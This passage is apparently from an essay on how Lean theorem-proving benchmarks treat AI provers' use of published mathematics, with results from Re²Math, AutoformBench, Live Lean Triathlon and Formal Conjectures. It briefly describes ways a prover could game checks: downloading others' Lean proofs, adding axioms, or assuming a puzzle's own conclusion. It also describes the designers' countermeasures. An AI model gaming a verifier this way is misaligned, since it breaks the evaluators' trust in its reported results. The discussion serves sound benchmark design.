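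Lyu and colleagues then gave the models Melo and Viviani's paper, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 picked out the right statement. Those two could understand the theorem, but without the paper they couldn't translate the proof's terms into the ones the theorem uses.

To formalise the paper, the prover would also have to define both collections of cones in Lean and prove that they overlap as Melo and Viviani say. The table compares the original authors' work with a typical fixed task.

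| Step | In the cubic threefold paper | In a fixed task |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a known kind of result is missing | The argument depends on how two collections of cones overlap | Seldom necessary, because the makers choose problems within reach of the library |
| Say what it would state | The shared cones are those that come from matroids | The prover may write such a lemma, but the score doesn't record it |
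| Find it | It is in a paper about cones | The prover can search the library but usually not the literature |
| Check its assumptions | The authors compare the definitions in two papers | Lean does this for any library result |
| Use it | A citation is enough | The prover needs a Lean proof, even if the result is famous |

### Why designers leave the literature out

Most of these omissions are deliberate. ProofNet aims for self-contained exercises, and Ravi and colleagues wanted problems whose proofs the current Mathlib could support. Otherwise, a failure might come from a gap in the library rather than a weakness in the prover.

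Designers also cut off internet access to prevent copying. *Live Lean Triathlon* introduced a benchmark of 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia and related lists. Cao, Qiu and colleagues looked for theorems that nobody had proved in Lean, but someone could publish a proof at any time, and a model with web access could then download it and pass every check. They therefore blocked web searches and commands that could fetch other people's code. A textbook proof would be a legitimate source, but allowing textbooks while blocking Lean proofs is much harder than disconnecting the network.

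Live searches also make results hard to reproduce, because search engines change their rankings. Each AI company has its own search system, so a comparison of two models may be a comparison of their search engines instead. Even Lyu and colleagues, whose subject is literature use, saved one set of Google Scholar results for each query and gave every model the same kind of access. They also did this because their tasks come from citations in real papers, so a model that could browse freely might find the paper behind a task and read the answer in its reference list.

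Some benchmarks allow literature use but don't record it. Lean Eval lets participants find proofs however they like, including by reading papers. A prover that found a lemma in a 1970s journal and proved it in Lean gets the same score as one that came up with the lemma itself.

Finally, the kernel can't check a citation. If a prover declared a published theorem as an axiom, the kernel couldn't distinguish it from a false statement that made the proof easier, so Ravi and colleagues reject any submission that adds an axiom.

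Published theorems can also contain misprints. *AutoformBench* describes one in *Learning with Submodular Functions*, where a formula for a minimum lacks two factors of ½. In the simplest case, the formula should give the smaller of 0 and x, but the printed version gives x − |x|, which is −6 instead of −3 when x = −3. A checker that accepted citations as proof would have accepted this misprint, but *AutoformBench* corrected the formula before giving it to any prover.

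There are good reasons for each restriction, but together the restrictions allow a prover to score 100% on a benchmark without ever looking for a theorem outside its library.

### Giving the prover its source

Two recent experiments tested how much it helps to give a prover the mathematics it would otherwise have to find. The first, Live Lean Triathlon, has three modes. In the bare mode, the model gets only the formal statement. In the sketch mode, it also gets intermediate lemmas stated in Lean, each with `sorry` in place of its proof. In the blueprint mode, it gets a proof in ordinary language.

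One of the theorems, due to Banach and Mazur, states roughly that any normed space with a countable dense subset can be embedded in the space of continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1 without changing any lengths. The usual proof relies on general facts about compact spaces that don't appear in the statement. The sketch and the blueprint both supply these facts, so the task doesn't test whether the model can recognise that it needs them.

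Cao and colleagues tested three models on 20 of the theorems. Claude Opus 4.7 solved eight without help and 14 when given either the written proof or the Lean lemmas, though it was faster and cheaper with the lemmas. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about as many as Claude when both had help, but it solved more than 14 without help, so it seems to have gained nothing from the extra material. It was also much slower than Claude.

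These results don't show that Claude lacked the necessary mathematics. Cao and colleagues observed that it tended to give up early, while DeepSeek kept searching. A list of lemmas gives a model a manageable next goal, and Claude may have needed one. The agent may also have had some help in the bare mode, since the printed instructions permit it to call another program for an informal proof and ask Google's Gemini for advice.

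In its second experiment, AutoformBench removed the textbook passage that normally comes with each task. Two models attempted all 341 tasks with and without the passage. Even with it, both models scored below their main results, apparently because this experiment used lower reasoning settings.

| Tasks solved | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| With the textbook | 204 | 136 |
| Without it | 200 | 133 |
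| Only with the textbook | 6 | 10 |
| Only without it | 2 | 7 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The models did read the passages, since Opus opened the textbook in 323 of its 341 runs. Having the textbook didn't make the Lean proofs systematically shorter either.

On a few tasks, the textbook did change the outcome. Rouché's theorem gives a condition under which two complex functions have the same number of zeros inside a curve. With the textbook, Opus split the proof into the same parts as the book and finished it. Without the textbook, Opus built the tools for counting zeros but stopped before connecting them to the number of times a curve winds around a point. The textbook hurt on a theorem about approximating matrices, where its argument led Opus to a version of the problem that lacked an essential condition. Without the textbook, Opus found a different proof that worked.

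The extra material made a large difference for Claude in the first experiment and almost none in the second, possibly because the kind of help differed. Cao and colleagues wrote their informal proofs for this purpose and ran an agent on drafts. Where the agent failed because the text was unclear, they split the argument into smaller lemmas. The finished blueprints also link each lemma to its name in Lean. The AutoformBench passages come mostly from lecture notes written for students.

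The experiments also used different versions of Claude, different agent systems and different theorems, and the gain in the first comes from only six theorems. To find out which of these differences matters, someone would have to give one model both kinds of text for the same theorems. That test would still measure only how well a model uses a source it already has. In both experiments, the researchers chose the source and gave it to the model.

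### What a model can remember

AutoformBench suggests that the textbook made little difference because strong models already know so much mathematics. This is plausible, since most of the passages come from public course notes, and a model that learned a standard proof of Rouché's theorem in training doesn't need to look it up. In Live Lean Triathlon, a theorem's Lean name can itself be a hint. The Banach–Mazur theorem appears as `banach_mazur`, which may be enough for a model to recall a textbook proof.

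This kind of recall is a form of literature use, and for well-known theorems it may be all a prover needs. But it can't help with results published after the model's training ended, and it is less reliable for obscure ones. For example, Gemini found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper was an unrecognised solution to one of Erdős's problems. Few texts would have repeated that remark, so a model would have had little chance to learn it.

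Memory can also fail when two fields use different names for the same idea, although models are sometimes very good at connecting them. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes a theorem that he and his colleagues had proved but not yet made public. It concerns closed, bounded, convex regions in d dimensions whose points have no negative coordinates. For any such region, they could choose at most 2⁸ᵈ points so that every point in the region is, in each coordinate, at most 32 times as large as one of the chosen points. They called the chosen points a ratio cover and wanted it for a problem in statistics.

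Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar known results. After eight minutes, it replied that a ratio cover is essentially an "approximate Pareto set", an idea from the study of decisions with several competing goals, and cited a 2000 paper on the subject. The model couldn't have memorized that link from the team's own paper. But it had a precise definition and a request for related work, so the exchange didn't test whether it could recognize that a search would be useful.

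Even a well-known theorem is useful only if its assumptions fit. One of the Re²Math tasks needs a theorem that Schoenberg published in 1941, which says that a continuous function is positive definite on a sphere exactly when it can be written as a weighted sum of certain standard polynomials with no negative weights. Schoenberg's paper was among the first 20 results for all seven models' queries, but only Claude Opus 4.5 returned a suitable theorem. Qwen3-235B returned a true theorem about positive definiteness that also required the function to be smooth and its derivatives to have particular signs. Nothing in the proof established those extra conditions, so the theorem could not be applied there.

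### Searching papers for theorems

Ordinary academic search engines return whole papers, but a mathematician often needs a single lemma. Two search engines released in 2026 look for individual theorems instead. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 8.07 million statements from about 1,900 textbooks and from 435,000 journal papers published between 1826 and 2025. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) describes a similar collection of 9.2 million theorems from online preprints and seven other sources. Its search engine compares the user's query with a short, ordinary-language description of each theorem. On queries written by professional mathematicians, it found the right theorem and the right paper substantially more often than earlier tools.

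Each collection is about 30 times the size of Mathlib, though papers often restate one another's theorems. A prover can search them by meaning, much as it uses LeanSearch v2 to find library results. But a theorem from a paper may depend on a definition 20 pages earlier, so individual statements are often hard to interpret on their own, as Ju and colleagues point out.

A larger index also doesn't help if the query is about the wrong subject. If the models had searched either collection for the monodromy of cubic threefolds, they would probably have found more theorems about cubic threefolds.

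### Erdős problems with solutions already in print

The best-known evidence of AI literature use comes from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. The site lists a problem as open if nobody has found a published solution, so some of its open problems were solved long ago. In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about a problem on the site, and it gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American. The magazine reported that AI tools had since helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly by searching the literature.

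Terence Tao started a public wiki that records such results by type. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports its counts:

| Type of AI contribution | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Search for existing literature | 80 |
| Solution found mainly by AI, with no comparable published work identified | 60 |
| Solution found mainly by AI, with comparable published work identified afterwards | 25 |
| Solution found mainly by AI, building on published work known beforehand | 40 |
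| Substantial collaboration between people and AI | More than 110 |

The second and third rows together cover about 85 solutions that looked new at first. For roughly three in ten, someone later found comparable published work. The true proportion could be higher, since people may not have found all the relevant papers yet. *From Solvers to Research* also describes a study in which Gemini worked through problems from Bloom's site. Of the 13 problems the study counts as addressed, eight already had solutions in the literature and five had solutions that seemed new.

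A formal proof can confirm that a result is correct, but not whether it was already known. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of the problems, number 397, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

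Some of these cases show more than good searching. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a problem that a language model solved with a formula from related areas of mathematics. Tao told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem had begun with the same standard moves, while the model took an entirely different route. Recognising that a formula from elsewhere will help is the first step in using an external lemma.

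It is much harder to say how often models can do this. Epoch AI, which has built a benchmark from Erdős problems, notes that people often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much they guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in its training data. A single success might come after hundreds of unreported failures, which a controlled test would have to count.

### Formal Conjectures and OpenAI's manuscripts

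This uncertainty also arises in a formal benchmark, Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, which has 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 that its maintainers list as open and 2,923 research problems with known solutions. The maintainers froze a set of 100 open problems so that researchers could compare provers over time. Their first runs, with modest budgets, solved none. *Formal Conjectures* reports that 17 of the 100 have since moved to the solved category. Thirteen now have formal proofs, and one follows from another newly solved conjecture. The remaining three turned out to have been settled already in the literature.

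Nobody could tell this from the Lean statements. If a prover had solved one of those three, the kernel would have accepted the proof, and the benchmark would have recorded it as the solution of an open problem. *Formal Conjectures* warns that other statements may be mislabelled for the same reason.

The solved problems show how much mathematics a Lean proof can't yet cite. The maintainers have recorded a formal proof for 1,234 of these 2,923 problems, or 42%. Most of the rest probably have a proof only on paper.

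These problems could also support a test of literature use. The maintainers chose 100 statements from outside the open category, half of them research results, and Claude Opus 5 proved 68% when it could run Lean. The research results have published proofs, but the models didn't necessarily receive them. Researchers could give the models those papers, rerun the test and see how much the score rises.

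OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 were roughly 9% of those it tried. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (2026).

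This is strong evidence that a model can do new mathematics without a person choosing the method for each problem. The release is weaker evidence about literature use, because the proof code can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the model found a key lemma in a paper, recalled it from training or worked it out again. To find out, researchers would need the model's working notes and a specialist's search for earlier results.

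### Scoring the search for a missing result

Re²Math comes closest to testing this skill directly. Lyu and colleagues collected 860 places in 631 papers where a proof cites an outside result to complete a step. They tested models on 200 of these, 40 from each of five areas of mathematics. For each one, the model described the missing result, wrote one search query, looked at up to 20 search results and opened at most one source. It then had to state a theorem from that source that would complete the step. Any suitable source counted, even if the paper had cited a different one.

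| Model | Described the missing result | Search found the authors' source | Stated a theorem its source supports | Theorem completes the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 10.5% | 24.0% | 7.0% |
| Grok 4 | 26.5% | 4.5% | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.5% | 6.0% | 24.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 25.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
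| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 40.5% | 6.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% |

The last column is the main score, which counts a theorem only if it comes from the source and completes the step. Kimi was best at describing what was missing, but it completed only seven of the 200 steps. Grok produced 83 theorems that its sources supported, but 76 of them didn't complete the step. Most of those 76 were true statements about a related topic, with the wrong assumptions or too weak a conclusion.

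Better search would solve only part of the problem. The team could obtain the text of the authors' own source for about a third of the tasks. When Claude was given that source directly, it found and stated the necessary theorem in nine of 71 cases (12.7%), the best result of any model.

These scores probably understate what an AI system can do now. None of the models is newer than early 2026, and they could make only one search and open one paper, while a current agent could run many searches and read many papers. A mathematician with the same limits might also do badly. Another language model graded the answers. A person who checked a sample of 175 largely agreed with it, but found three of the 45 successes invalid, including one of Claude's 14.

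The first column also needs careful interpretation. A model gets credit if its description matches the role of the result the authors used, so a good plan for a different proof could count as wrong. The model also doesn't have to recognise that it needs an outside result. Every task comes from a place where the authors cited one, and the instructions ask which theorem would complete the next step, so a model that always assumes a result is missing would not be penalised. The column therefore measures whether a model can identify the missing result once it knows there is one.

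No published test seems to measure whether a prover recognises, without being told, that it needs an outside result. Such a test would have to include some tasks that can be solved without one.

### A test with matched tasks

A card puzzle shows how such a test could work. If you deal a deck of 52 cards into 13 piles of four, can you always take one card from each pile and get all 13 ranks, from ace to king?

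You can, and the usual proof relies on Hall's marriage theorem. For a finite collection of sets, the theorem says that you can choose a different element from each set if, for every k, any k of the sets together contain at least k elements. Here, each pile gives a set of ranks. Any k piles contain 4k cards, and each rank appears on only four cards, so those piles contain at least k ranks. The puzzle isn't stated in terms of sets, so the prover has to recognise that the theorem applies.

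Researchers could remove Hall's theorem from a copy of Mathlib, along with anything that follows from it. They could put the theorem into a large, fixed collection of papers under another name, such as "distinct representatives". Then they would run the same prover under four conditions, with the same budget each time:

| What the prover receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| Hall's theorem, stated in Lean as an assumption | Apply the theorem |
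| The page of the paper that contains the theorem | Translate the theorem into Lean and apply it |
| The whole collection, with a search tool | Notice the need, find the theorem, translate it and apply it |
| Neither the theorem nor the collection | Remember the theorem or find another proof |

The difference between the first two scores would show how much trouble the translation causes. A further drop in the third score would show how hard it is to recognise that the theorem is needed and to find it. If the prover did no better with the collection than without it, access to the literature would not have helped. Pham and colleagues' TheoremBench already compares the first condition with bare statements, but it doesn't include a search of the literature.

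The test could let the prover assume a published result once the prover has stated that result in Lean, which would separate finding a theorem from proving it again. Lean would check that the puzzle follows from the assumption. The prover could cheat by assuming the puzzle's own conclusion, so a second check would compare the assumption with an expert's Lean version of the published theorem. The equivalence test by Li and colleagues would suit this second check because it limits the steps that can be used to derive one statement from the other.

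Each puzzle would also have a partner that needs no outside result. For instance, the prover might have to show that you can take one card from each pile without taking the same card twice, which is true of any choice because the piles don't overlap. That example is too easy for a real test, where the partner would have to look as hard as the original so that the prover couldn't tell them apart by apparent difficulty. Before searching, the prover would declare whether it needs an outside result and, if so, describe that result. The test would count it as an error either to miss the need for an outside result or to declare a need where there is none, so a prover that always declared a need would be right only half the time.

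Another variation could test whether the prover checks assumptions. The version of Hall's theorem above covers finitely many sets, and it can fail for infinitely many. One example is the set of all positive whole numbers together with the sets {1}, {2}, {3} and so on. Any k of these sets contain at least k numbers between them, but you can't choose a different number from each set, because any number you choose from the first set is also the only member of another. A prover that tried to use the finite theorem here would have found the right paper but missed the assumption that there are finitely many sets.

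Hall's theorem is too famous for the real test, because any strong model would remember it. The test would need theorems newer than the models' training data, and researchers would have to replace them as new models came out. Finding candidates should be fairly easy, since the Re²Math team collected its 860 examples largely automatically. Writing correct Lean versions would take much more work, as Browning and colleagues found when they translated theorems from a leading journal.
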